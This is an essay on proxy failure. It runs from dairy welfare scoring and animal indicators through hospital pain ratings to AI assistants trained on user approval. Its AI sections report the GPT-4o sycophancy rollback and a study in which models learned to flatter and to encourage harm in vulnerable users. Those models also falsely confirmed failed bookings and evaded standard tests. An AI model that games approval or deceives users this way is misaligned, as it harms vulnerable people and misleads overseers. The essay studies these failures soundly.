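Lardy and colleagues rewrote both criteria. For disease, they asked nine welfare scientists to score different levels of each disorder from 0 to 100, including the level that deserved a 0, and fitted a smooth curve to the answers. A farm now gets a separate score for each disorder, and mastitis continues to cost points as it spreads. The new rule then takes the three lowest scores, $S_a \leq S_b \leq S_c$, and combines them with a Choquet integral:

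$$S = S_a + (S_b - S_a)\,\mu_{bc} + (S_c - S_b)\,\mu_c.$$

The formula starts from the worst score and adds only part of the amount by which the other two exceed it. $\mu_{bc}$ is the weight of the two better scores as a pair, and $\mu_c$ is the weight of the best score alone.

The paper gives 0.155 for the pair and 0.3 for the single score. These look reversed, because in a Choquet integral a group can't weigh less than one of its members. Taken as printed, they would also punish a farmer for treating his cows. Suppose the three lowest scores are 20, 80 and 90. The printed weights give

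$$20 + 60 \times 0.155 + 10 \times 0.3 = 32.3.$$

If the farmer then improves the middle score from 80 to 90, the result falls to 30.85. With the weights swapped, it rises from 39.55 to 41, as it should. The simplest explanation is that the two weights were swapped in the text.

| Three lowest disease scores | Plain average | Weights as printed | Weights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 80, 90 | 63.3 | 32.3 | 39.55 |
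| 20, 90, 90 | 66.7 | 30.85 | 41 |
| 0, 100, 100 | 66.7 | 15.5 | 30 |

Either way, the result for 20, 80 and 90 is far below the plain average of 63.3. If the mastitis herd scored 0 for its infection rate and 100 for everything else (last row), it would get 30 with the swapped weights, less than half its old score. Those weights also give the farmer a reason to start with the worst disorder, since each point gained on it adds 0.7 points to the result, compared with only about 0.15 for each point gained on either of the others.

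The new rule also has a gap, because it covers nine disorders but counts only the three worst scores. If a herd scores 20, 80 and 90 on its worst disorders and 100 on the other six, all six could fall to 90 without changing the result. Few farmers would notice this, and it is probably acceptable in a rule that stops good scores from hiding a terrible one.

Lardy and colleagues replaced the decision tree for thirst with a sliding scale. A herd with at least two clean drinkers gets 60 points for 4 centimetres of trough per cow, 80 for 5 centimetres and 100 for 6. Dirt can reduce the score to as little as a third. Adding a drinker now raises the score gradually.

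They tested both versions on imaginary farms. A computer picked a random combination of measures, then shifted each measure once, one after another, by a fifth of its range and recorded the change in the score after each shift. It repeated this 500 times. Under the original rules, the number of water bowls had about four times as much influence on the final category as mastitis (0.25 against 0.06 on the paper's scale). Under the new rules, mastitis rose to 0.13 and the number of water bowls fell below 0.01.

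Lardy and colleagues also ran the test using the range of conditions found on 491 real farms in ten European countries. The influence of nearly every disease on the good-health score then rose by 60% to 165%.

Water still had some influence. The cleanliness of the drinkers tied for the largest effect on the final category, at 0.39, three times the figure for mastitis. This is partly because the test treated drinkers as either dirty or clean, so every change went from one extreme to the other, but a farmer can make that same change by scrubbing them.

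Lardy and colleagues then compared the two versions with expert opinion. Four animal scientists had rated 44 farms in Denmark and Austria, and the new version fitted their ratings slightly better (p = 0.061, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance). Local vets had rated 60 Dutch farms as weak, sufficient or good, and neither version fitted those ratings better. The paper's conclusion that the new version performs better is fair for its response to disease, but there is little evidence that it agrees better with experts about whole farms.

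Expert opinion isn't a very firm standard, since the experts can't see how the cows feel either. Lardy and colleagues mention a herd that one expert placed in the best category and another in the worst.

### What farmers change before an inspection

*Simplified Internal Audits of the Welfare Quality Protocol in Dairy Farms* (Ferreira, Stilwell and Stilwell, 2025) provides some direct evidence about certification. The study followed seven Portuguese farms in their first year of certification. A vet visited each farm, checked a short list of indicators and recommended changes. A certification company carried out the full inspection an average of 52 days later. Farms had to be rated "enhanced" or "excellent" to earn the certificate.

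Ferreira and colleagues compared five indicators across the two visits. Two farms added drinkers and cleaned their troughs more often, and both then got the highest score for water. Four farms improved their scores for disbudding, the removal of a calf's horn buds, after the vet urged farmers to use anaesthetics and painkillers. Body condition, lameness and skin damage, the three indicators measured on the cows themselves, did not improve consistently.

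The farmers changed what they could change quickly, which one would expect whether they were working towards a score or sincerely wanted healthier cows. Lameness can take longer than 52 days to improve, and it varies with the weather and the time since the last hoof trim. The study had no comparison group of farms without an upcoming inspection, and different people did the two assessments.

The quick changes made under the pressure of certification do seem to have done the animals some good. Cows benefit from clean water, and a calf is much better off if it gets an anaesthetic before its horn buds are burned out. The main worry is whether the improvements last. Ferreira and colleagues, two of whom work for a consultancy, warn that farmers may keep them up only until the official inspection, and recommend regular visits by a welfare consultant.

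Some scores are also easy to raise without changing anything. An inspector can see a new drinker, but the assessors had to rely on farmers' accounts of how they controlled pain during disbudding. In the Norwegian study, Barry and colleagues similarly took the number of difficult births and the hours cows spent at pasture from farmers' records or memories. There is no sign that anyone lied, but a farmer could have raised a score by doing so, without treating the cows any better.

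All this happened in the middle of the scale. Barry and colleagues assessed 155 Norwegian herds, of which 86 were enhanced, 67 acceptable and two unclassified. None of the 254 farms in the Norwegian, British and Portuguese studies reached the top category, excellent. The highest Norwegian scores were 66.2 for health and 67.5 for behaviour, so a herd could have reached the top category only by scoring over 80 for both feeding and housing.

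The Norwegian results also include a real case of compensation. Every herd got 100 for ease of movement, because the study left out farms that keep their cows tied. Scores for comfort around resting were much lower, and one herd got only 5 out of 100, but no herd got less than 40 for housing overall.

Nobody therefore knows much about what an excellent score means in practice. The top category might include farms where animals live very well, but it might also include farms that had found ways to satisfy all 49 measures that the designers never pictured. A program told to maximize the score would aim for this untested part of the scale.

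### Stress hormones and proxy failure

Researchers in several fields have separately found that rewarding a measure can make it less reliable. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, try to explain these cases with one theory, which they call *proxy failure*. Their opening example, which resembles the story of the cobras, is from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid residents for every rat's tail they delivered and some residents began farming rats.

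In the theory, a *regulator* with a goal rewards or selects *agents* according to a proxy. John and colleagues argue that a pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough for some actions to raise the proxy without serving the goal. Killing a rat serves both the goal and the proxy, while breeding one serves only the proxy. Actions that serve only the proxy often seem to be easier, so agents tend to drift towards them. The agents needn't intend to cheat, or even have minds, since evolution can select a peacock's tail in the same way.

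Dairy certification meets both conditions, since the category affects a farm's sales and a farmer can raise it without addressing the worst welfare problem in the barn. But John and colleagues say only that the proxy will come under pressure, not that it must fail. A proxy may hold up if its causal link to the goal is so direct that nobody can fake it. Failure is also less likely when a bad proxy hurts the regulator. For example, a company that rewards its staff for the wrong thing may go bankrupt, while a certifier that passes lame herds faces less risk unless shoppers find out.

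Browning and Veit (2023), in *Animal Welfare Science, Performance Metrics, and Proxy Failure*, argue that the field's favourite measures have already come under pressure. Animal welfare science began in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when many scientists regarded talk of animals' feelings as unscientific. Researchers who wanted respect chose bodily measures, especially heart rate and stress hormones such as cortisol. These suited the leading definition of welfare at the time, which was how well an animal copes with its situation. Journals, companies and policymakers then had reasons to keep using them. According to Browning and Veit, lowering the markers of stress came to matter more than asking what was good for the animals, which is partly why researchers were slow to study pleasure.

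The history is plausible, but Browning and Veit offer no new data, and it isn't clear that optimization made cortisol a worse measure of welfare. Cortisol was always ambiguous, and the history would look much the same if the field had chosen a mediocre indicator and kept using it. To show that optimization made it worse, one would need evidence that cortisol tracked welfare better before low levels were rewarded.

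In their response to the commentaries, John and colleagues distinguish *open* proxy failure, where the proxy was poor to begin with, from *closed* proxy failure, where it gets worse because people optimize it. They count stress markers as closed because scientists favour measures that are easy to read, rather than accurate, and then rely on them heavily. Better indicators will fix an open failure, but if the failure is closed, the new indicators will come under the same pressure once people start to rely on them.

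John and colleagues described a "proxy treadmill", in which each new measure fails in turn and needs replacing. Browning and Veit are fairly optimistic that this cycle can end. They think a few carefully chosen proxies, each representing a different aspect of welfare, could form a stable set because together they have a direct causal link to how the animal feels.

John and colleagues don't answer this claim directly, but they respond to two other commentaries that recommend using several proxies. They agree that variety can make failure less likely or slower, because the strengths of one measure may make up for the weaknesses of another. But they deny that it removes the risk, because any system that ranks its options consistently behaves as though it had a single score, and a score built from many measures can still fail. They are more hopeful about systems that give up some consistency,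 either by using proxies that conflict or by changing proxies before agents can learn to game them.

The dairy scheme's history gives some support to each side. It had 49 measures, yet one criterion still predicted the outcome on most farms, so having many measures is not enough. Browning and Veit could reply that they asked for careful selection, and that the problem was how the scheme combined its measures. But their argument depends on finding indicators that can't change unless the animal's feelings do, and both stress hormones and water troughs can change without any change in how a cow feels.

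### Removing the sign and leaving the cause

Keepers also have a cruder way to improve an indicator, which is to make the animal unable to show it.

Laying hens in crowded or bare housing sometimes peck out one another's feathers, partly because they have too little to forage in, and the pecking can end in cannibalism. Many farmers trim the tips of the chicks' beaks so that later pecks do less harm. Pigs with nothing to root in may chew each other's tails, and farmers cut the tails short to prevent it. European Union law requires farmers to improve the pigs' conditions first, but tail docking remains common. Some horses habitually grip a fence or stable door with their teeth and gulp air, which is called crib-biting. This is more common in horses that spend long hours in a stable and eat little hay. A tight collar reduces crib-biting by making the movement uncomfortable, but it doesn't change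 the horse's housing or diet.

An inspector who counted bald patches, bitten tails or bouts of crib-biting would record an improvement in each case, but how much welfare actually improves varies. A beak trim hurts, but it also spares other hens some painful wounds. Crib-biting wears down a horse's teeth, so a collar that deters it may do a little good too. But if the horse bites the door because it is frustrated, the collar mostly removes the evidence of that frustration, and may also take away one of the few things the horse could do about it.

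Schemes can guard against this by scoring the procedure as well as the sign. Welfare Quality treats dehorning and tail docking in cows as problems in their own right and records whether the farmer used painkillers. In tests by Lardy and colleagues, the method of dehorning affected the health score under the original rules more than lameness did. No Portuguese farm got full marks on this measure, because that required leaving calves with their horns, which most dairy farmers refuse to do. Schemes can protect against only those procedures that their designers know about in advance.

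Breeding can remove a sign of fear without involving any procedure that an inspector could find. Suppose a breeder keeps the chicks of whichever hens flinch least when a person walks by. After twenty generations, his birds rarely flinch. They may feel less fear, or they may feel as much as their ancestors did and show less of it. He can't tell which from how little they flinch, because he bred them to flinch less.

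The best-known version of this problem is the case of blind hens. An inherited condition leaves some chickens blind from birth, and they reportedly cope better with crowding and peck each other less than sighted birds do. Philosophers have asked whether farmers should then breed blind hens for crowded barns. If welfare is how an animal feels over time, and blind hens do suffer less, it is hard to say why farmers shouldn't. Many people still find the idea repugnant. Some argue that it wrongs an animal to take away an ability typical of its species, even if the animal never misses it. Others say the comparison is unfair because the farmer could give sighted hens more room. Blind hens may also miss out on pleasures that counting pecks would not detect.

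The disagreement is difficult because the hen might really be better off. This makes her less like the horse in a collar than like the people Bill Hibbard worried about in 2012, whom a machine had modified to make them easier to satisfy. We can use a welfare score to compare two hens in the same barn, but not to decide whether someone should have changed the barn to suit the hen.

### How far farm pressure resembles an AI's

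Farms put real pressure on welfare indicators, but slowly. A full Welfare Quality inspection takes seven or eight hours on a farm with 200 cows, according to Ferreira and colleagues, and certified farms have one a year. The protocol dates from 2009, Heath and colleagues published their criticism in 2014, and the repaired formula appeared in 2023. A scheme can last 14 years with a known type of flaw if the farms it scores change gradually. A program that asks a million people how they feel every evening gets a million results a day, and could find and exploit a comparable flaw within days.

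Automatic monitoring is beginning to narrow this gap. Companies sell cameras that score how cows walk, and collars that record how long they spend eating and chewing cud. A farmer who gets daily lameness scores can treat a cow sooner and compare two kinds of flooring without waiting for next year's inspection. The same scores would also reveal which unhealthy gaits the camera scores as healthy. As long as a person reads the scores and decides what to do, this is still ordinary farming, only quicker. If software adjusted the feed, lighting and ventilation to raise the scores, the barn would be much closer to the engineer's barn full of goats.

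Farmers also have fewer ways to influence an animal's judgement. They can change its housing, its body and, over generations, its breed, but they can't talk to a cow about what she should expect from a barn. Taming is probably the closest they come. To score a herd's relationship with people, an inspector walks up to the cows and records how close she gets before they back away. In the Norwegian herds, she could touch about 60% of them. A farmer could raise that figure by having strangers hand out treats for a few weeks, and the cows might well be happier for it, even if the staff still handled them roughly in the milking parlour. An AI that talks to people can attempt something similar with every belief that affects their answers.

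The largest difference between a farmer and an optimizing program may be how well each searches for ways to raise the score. Welfare Quality's scoring calculator is free to use online, so any farmer could enter imaginary farms and look for the easiest improvement, but most have little time for that. Lardy and colleagues used a computer to score about 25,000 imaginary farms, changing only one measure at a time because they wanted to understand the score, not beat it. A program designed to maximize the score would try combinations, and it would soon find that six diseases can get slightly worse without lowering the score. A farmer who found the same loophole would still see the sick cows every morning, but the program would have only the score to guide it.

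## What has happened when people's reported satisfaction became the target?

A cow can't change her gait to reward or punish an inspector, but people can change their reported satisfaction for similar reasons. Governments and hospitals noticed this before AI companies did.

### Happiness as a national goal

Frey and Gallus (2013) argue in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* that a government can't trust a national happiness index once raising it becomes the government's main goal. They think life-satisfaction surveys normally work well, because random influences such as the weather cancel out in a large sample. But an official target gives two groups a reason to distort the result.

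Citizens can misreport their happiness to make a political point. A left-wing voter under a right-wing government may understate her happiness, while a supporter of the government may overstate his. Governments have more ways to manipulate the results. Their statisticians could leave prisoners out of the survey, follow up with reluctant respondents only in prosperous districts, or discard very low answers as insincere. If the index still fell, ministers could adopt a different one.

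Frey and Gallus make an argument about life satisfaction but don't give a case of a government manipulating a happiness index. Their evidence is that governments have often manipulated figures for debt, unemployment and inflation. The claim that citizens would lie about their satisfaction seems weaker, because one answer among thousands barely changes an average. People have little to gain from lying, although some might do it to vent.

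Frey and Gallus recommend publishing many indicators, partly because politicians would find it hard to manipulate all of them at once. They also think that instead of trying to maximize happiness, governments should provide conditions such as the rule of law, free media and suitable jobs, and let people pursue happiness in their own way.

### Patient satisfaction and opioids

American hospitals are one example, though the target was patients' approval of their care. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, based part of its payments to hospitals on a patient survey that included questions about pain control. According to Time's *The Obamacare Quirk That Is Fueling the Opioid Epidemic*, the survey made up 30% of a hospital's performance score in 2015. Pain control was one of the survey's eight equally weighted parts, so it counted for 3.75% of the score.

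Critics feared that doctors would prescribe more opioids to get better ratings. In a question-and-answer session published by the Quality Reporting Center (2016), a speaker for the programme said the pain score had a negligible effect on payments. Medicare still removed the pain questions from the payment formula later that year. The stated purpose was to "eliminate any financial pressure clinicians may feel to overprescribe medications", according to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *CMS removes pain management questions from HCAHPS survey* (2016).

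Some evidence supported the critics' fear. The American Hospital Association's *15% of Medicare patients fill new opioid prescription within week of discharge* describes a study of patients who left hospital in 2011. Hospitals with better pain-control ratings had more patients who started opioids after discharge, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the prescriptions were appropriate. *The association of patient satisfaction based incentives* reports a survey of family doctors in Colorado. Among those whose practices used satisfaction surveys, 36% of doctors with a financial incentive said the surveys affected their opioid prescribing at least slightly, compared with 12% of the others. Only 146 of the 1,404 doctors who received the questionnaire answered it.

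Other studies found no sign that prescribing more opioids raises ratings. Lee and colleagues (2017) compared prescriptions with pain ratings for 31,481 surgical patients at 47 Michigan hospitals. The hospitals that prescribed the least averaged 69.5 for pain control, and those that prescribed the most averaged 69.1, according to HealthExec's *Prescribing more opioids won’t affect HCAHPS scores*. *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy* (Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021) found that satisfaction scores didn't change when one institution cut its prescribing, although only 25 of the study's 113 patients had surgery after the cut.

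*Impact of opioid-free analgesia on pain severity and patient satisfaction after discharge* followed 4,273 surgical patients in 25 countries. The typical patient with an opioid prescription spent 20% of the week after discharge in severe pain, compared with 10% for the typical patient without one. Doctors probably prescribed opioids to patients they expected to have more pain, so this difference doesn't show that opioids caused the pain. Both groups gave their pain treatment a median rating of 90 out of 100, so satisfaction with the treatment was a poor measure of how much pain patients had.

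The payments do seem to have raised pain management scores. Marginal Revolution's *How well did Medicare pay-for-performance work?* (2021) quotes the abstract of a paper by Liu, Gauri and Jindal, who compared similar hospitals over several years and found that pain management was the only measure that improved in response to the payments. If extra opioids don't raise these scores, hospitals may have improved them by treating pain better or explaining the treatment more clearly. In that case, Medicare may have dropped the only part of the incentive that worked. The evidence for the opioid story is fairly thin, though the story is often told as a clear example of a target backfiring.

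### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

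As in the dairy scheme, a high score on one measure can compensate for a low score on another. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on predicted thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If its weight drops to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, even though the individual scores are the same. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

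The new version generally did well on the standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the positive results and launched the new version.

The A/B test compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These measure much the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had encouraged, so the test wasn't an independent check. The testers' unease was weaker evidence by the usual standards, because it came from a few people and wasn't quantified, but it had a source other than user approval.

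The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

The episode is the clearest public case of a company optimizing a widely used assistant partly for users' approval and getting something it didn't want. It doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, because several things had changed at once, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI's account also includes no measurements of mood or life satisfaction, so we can't tell from it whether the people who pressed thumbs-up were any happier.

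### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models using only the approval of simulated users as feedback. In each round, a model talked to thousands of these users, and a second model decided how each would rate the conversation. The researchers then trained the first model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, which had already had safety training and mostly behaved well at the start.

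| Situation | Why the simulated user approves | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tells a chatbot therapist that they badly want to do something harmful, such as take drugs | They like being supported | Encourage them |
| Someone asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | They can't see the failure and dislike hearing about it | Say the booking went through, or cast doubt on the trip |
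| Someone asks whether to try something harmful for the first time | If they try it they enjoy it, and rate the rest of the conversation higher | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Someone asks a political question | They like agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the third situation, the simulated users really did have a good experience, at least in the short term, and their ratings reflected it. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but it shows that fake ratings aren't the only problem, since a rating can be accurate when given and still reward bad advice.

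It is also unrealistic to assume that every user of a chatbot therapist would reward it for encouraging them to take drugs. In a further experiment, only some users did, and the rest preferred sensible advice. The text describing each user contained hints that the first group were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the second were independent. Even when only 2% of users were in the vulnerable group, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and give the others appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't say that anyone was gullible.

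The model was not instructed in training to look for vulnerable people. It learned to treat vulnerable users differently from others because doing so earned the highest total approval. This difference in treatment also makes the behaviour hard to find. A reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users also scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

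Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. The models did score better on the standard tests, so the remedy mostly hid the problem. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the trained model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began subtly steering people away from booking.

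When the researchers let a trained model write out private reasoning before it answered, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Designers who read such reasoning to check an AI that optimizes happiness would have been reassured. But the text may not describe how the model reaches its answer.

The results support the theoretical worry about systems that can influence the people who reward them. The same pattern appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. But the users were simulated, so the experiment measured predicted approval and can't show how many real people would reward such answers. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harm than training over one or two, so the prediction about long-term manipulation remains largely untested.

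### How people rated conversations that could mislead them

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied *disempowerment* among real users of Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They define disempowerment as having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgements that aren't authentically one's own, or acting against one's values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation had this potential if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion, told someone whether they were a good person, or wrote all their romantic messages for them.

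Another Claude model rated the risks in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe risk was that a conversation would distort the user's view of reality, which the model found in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks were most common in personal matters, appearing in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

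The grades are approximate. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% were within one level of a human's grade, but the scale has only four levels, so a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every grade except "severe".

The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so more generous ratings on some subjects, such as relationships compared with programming, don't fully explain it.

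The ratings changed when there were signs of actual harm. People who had acted against their values on Claude's advice, or had taken on a moral judgement that wasn't theirs, gave far fewer thumbs-up than average. Some had sent a message Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. But people who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average.

Part of the difference in ratings comes from how the researchers identified harm. They counted regret as one sign of a harmful action, and people who regret a conversation will tend to rate it badly. Their signs of a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which people are likely to follow with a thumbs-up. The ratings alone therefore don't show that people notice bad advice but not false beliefs, though that may be true.

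These figures also come only from people who chose to press a button, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Still, a general dislike of being flattered or told what to do should have shown up in the ratings, and it didn't. That is a good reason not to train an assistant on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone.

Sharma and colleagues did not optimize anything in this part of the study. In a separate test, they wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the ones that scored highest on a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones. A carefully trained reward model may therefore avoid the bias in raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but this one did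 little to filter out disempowering answers.

The study measured only approval. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to an answer that confirms their suspicions about a neighbour may be frightened and miserable for weeks afterwards and never change the rating.

### Trials that measured how people fared

A few experiments have measured more than approval. Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran two with 1,604 people, who either read about a personal conflict or discussed a real one of their own with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who didn't. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Because the researchers assigned the answers at random, this is stronger evidence than the Claude ratings that people approve of flattery and that it affects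 what they want to do next. The experiments don't show that flattery made people less happy, and the researchers made the chatbot sycophantic themselves rather than training it on the participants' ratings.

Fang and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked at OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation, then measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. Heavy use may have caused this, but lonely people may also have talked to the chatbot more. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better than not.

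Other experiments found benefits. De Freitas and colleagues (2025) reported that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by about 6.1 points among people who used it and 2.6 points among those on a waiting list. Some of this difference could come from attention or the expectation of improvement, since people on a waiting list get neither.

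Therabot's designers trained it on conversations written by experts, then used patients' symptom scores to test whether it worked. Nobody rewarded the chatbot for lowering those scores, so the scores could still serve as evidence. The results are an encouraging sign that a chatbot can improve someone's mood, but they don't show what would have happened if the designers had trained Therabot to make patients report fewer symptoms.

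### Rewarding or scoring long-term well-being

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This would fix some of the failures that Williams and colleagues found. A traveller who believes a fake booking is real gives a good rating today and a terrible one at the airport, so using the later rating would reduce the system's incentive to lie.

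Measuring satisfaction later doesn't help when the person never finds out they were wrong. Most of the Claude users who had acted on a false belief still believed it when the conversation ended. A longer period also gives a system more time to change the standards people use to judge it. Even long-term satisfaction with an assistant is still approval of a product. A person can be satisfied with a chatbot for years while the rest of their life gets worse, or stop using a good one because they no longer need it.

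Some developers have tried to score assistants on well-being more directly. The Flourishing AI Benchmark (2025) tests a model with 1,229 questions across seven areas, such as relationships, health and meaning, and uses other models to grade the answers. Of the 28 models tested at its launch, the best scored 72 out of 100. The benchmark combines the area scores with a geometric mean, so high scores in some areas make up less for a low score in another than they would in an ordinary average. A model that scored 80 in six areas and 20 in the seventh would get about 66 instead of 71.

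But the benchmark grades the advice without following the people who take it, so it measures neither their mood nor their life satisfaction. It is closer to inspecting the barn than examining the cows. Gabriel and colleagues describe this as a wider gap in AI evaluation. They say most tests look at the model in isolation, and they recommend studying how assistants interact with people and affect society as a whole. For well-being, this would mean asking people about their lives months later, which is slow and expensive. A developer who then trained the assistant on those answers would need another way to check whether people were still answering honestly.

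### A device that responds to a sign of depression

In 2021, Katherine Scangos and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, described a medical treatment in which an algorithm acts on a person's brain in response to a measured sign of mood. Their patient was a 36-year-old woman whose severe depression hadn't responded to other treatments.

The doctors spent ten days recording from temporary electrodes in her brain and stimulating different places while she told them how she felt. They found a pattern of fast electrical activity in her amygdala, a region involved in emotion, that appeared when her symptoms were bad. They also found a place near the brain's reward system where a small current relieved those symptoms. They then implanted a device that detects the pattern and delivers a few seconds of current each time it appears. Doctors call this *closed-loop* stimulation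 because the device's recordings control its output.

The woman's score on a standard depression scale, which clinicians fill in after an interview, fell from 33 to 14 soon after the doctors turned the device on. Within several months it was below 10, which counts as remission. One patient can't show how often the treatment would work, and part of her improvement may have come from the hope and attention that go with a new treatment.

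Like a happiness program, the device measures a sign of a person's state and acts directly on her brain, but it doesn't search for ways to make the sign go away. The doctors chose where to stimulate, how strong a current to use and which pattern triggers it, and they limited stimulation to about half an hour a day. They also judged the treatment by clinical interview, which the device had no access to.

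An engineer could build a version of the device that adjusted its own current until the amygdala pattern disappeared. It might relieve depression faster, or it might reach a setting that suppresses the pattern without relieving the depression. The amygdala recording would look the same in both cases, so the doctors would still have to ask the patient how she felt.

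## Which lessons from animal welfare assessment still transfer?

The doctors who treated the depressed woman kept one measure, their own interview with her, away from the device that acted on her brain. Animal welfare inspectors do something similar when they assess farms that other people run. The inspectors have seven other habits that might help the designers of a happiness program, if they still work on a system that searches for high scores.

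Applying lessons from animal welfare assessment to AI that optimizes measured human happiness is largely an inference, because people who borrow from animal welfare science for AI have mostly asked whether AI systems themselves have welfare. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) suggests adapting the marker method, which uses observable signs to estimate how likely an animal is to be conscious. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), which combines verbal and behavioural tests, cites Browning's work on animal indicators. Browning and Veit come closest to recommending their field's approach more widely. They are confident that other fields can partly overcome proxy failure by using varied measures "without becoming too attached to any single one", but they don't discuss AI systems that try to make people happy.

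### Combine measures whose errors are independent

Welfare scientists combine measures such as hormone levels, limping and which pen an animal chooses, because an accident that distorts one measure probably won't distort the others. An optimizing program, however, searches for actions that distort all of them at once. This is why correlated errors limited how much ensembles of reward models could help.

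The practice of using independent measures still transfers, but "independent" has to mean something different when a program is optimizing them. In ordinary use, an evening mood rating and a smile-detecting camera may have unrelated errors, since bad light affects only the camera. But a program can raise both by telling a joke just before it asks for the rating. The designer therefore has to ask whether a single action could push two measures up together. This is harder when the measures are an evening rating and what the person's sister tells a stranger a month later, although the program could still coach the person in what to tell her sister.

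### Limit compensation

Welfare Quality's repaired disease score gives most weight to a herd's worst problem, so good results elsewhere can't hide it. An optimizer scored this way also concentrates its effort on whichever measure is lowest. Suppose a program scores someone's mood at 7, her friendships at 6 and her sleep at 4, and only the lowest score counts. If the sleep score comes from asking "Did you sleep well?", the program's whole reward depends on an answer it can easily influence. This kind of rule isn't much use unless each measure is fairly hard to fake.

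The limit on compensation transfers, and designers should apply it to people as well as to measures. It may be even more valuable between people. Suppose a change raises the happiness of 98 users out of 100 by 0.2 points and lowers that of the other two by 5 points each. The average still rises by about 0.1, so a program trained on the average would keep the change. Williams and colleagues saw a similar pattern in simulation, where a model learned to harm the vulnerable 2% and treat everyone else well. A minimum standard for every group would rule out such a change, provided the designers can tell who is in each group.

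### Record conditions as well as responses

Farm metrics mostly measure outcomes such as disease, but according to Food Ethics Council guidance, an assessor can also use an input as a stand-in. For example, a cage-free system might stand in for dustbathing and foraging, which matter to hens but don't yet have a practical measure.

Causal indicators of this kind are harder than ratings for a persuasive program to distort. Conversation can change how a woman rates her cold bedroom without changing the reading on her thermometer. But a program can provide a condition in a form that does no good, for instance by filling a shy man's week with dinners to meet a target for social contact. This is a bigger problem for people than for hens, because hens have broadly similar needs while people differ a lot in how much company they want.

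This practice transfers if each person helps decide which conditions matter and designers use those conditions to check the ratings. If someone's ratings jump when nothing else in her life has changed, an auditor would know to start by investigating whether the program manipulated her or had a good conversation with her.

### Validate by intervention

The goat researchers changed the animals' circumstances and checked whether the indicators changed too. Testers of an AI should also work backwards from the score and search for actions that raise it without helping anyone.

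Testers can't observe happiness directly, so they can't be certain that an action didn't increase it. They can start with actions that could hardly matter to anyone's life, such as swapping the order of two questions or changing the colour of the rating slider. If one of these raises the average rating by half a point, the rating has a fault that a program could exploit.

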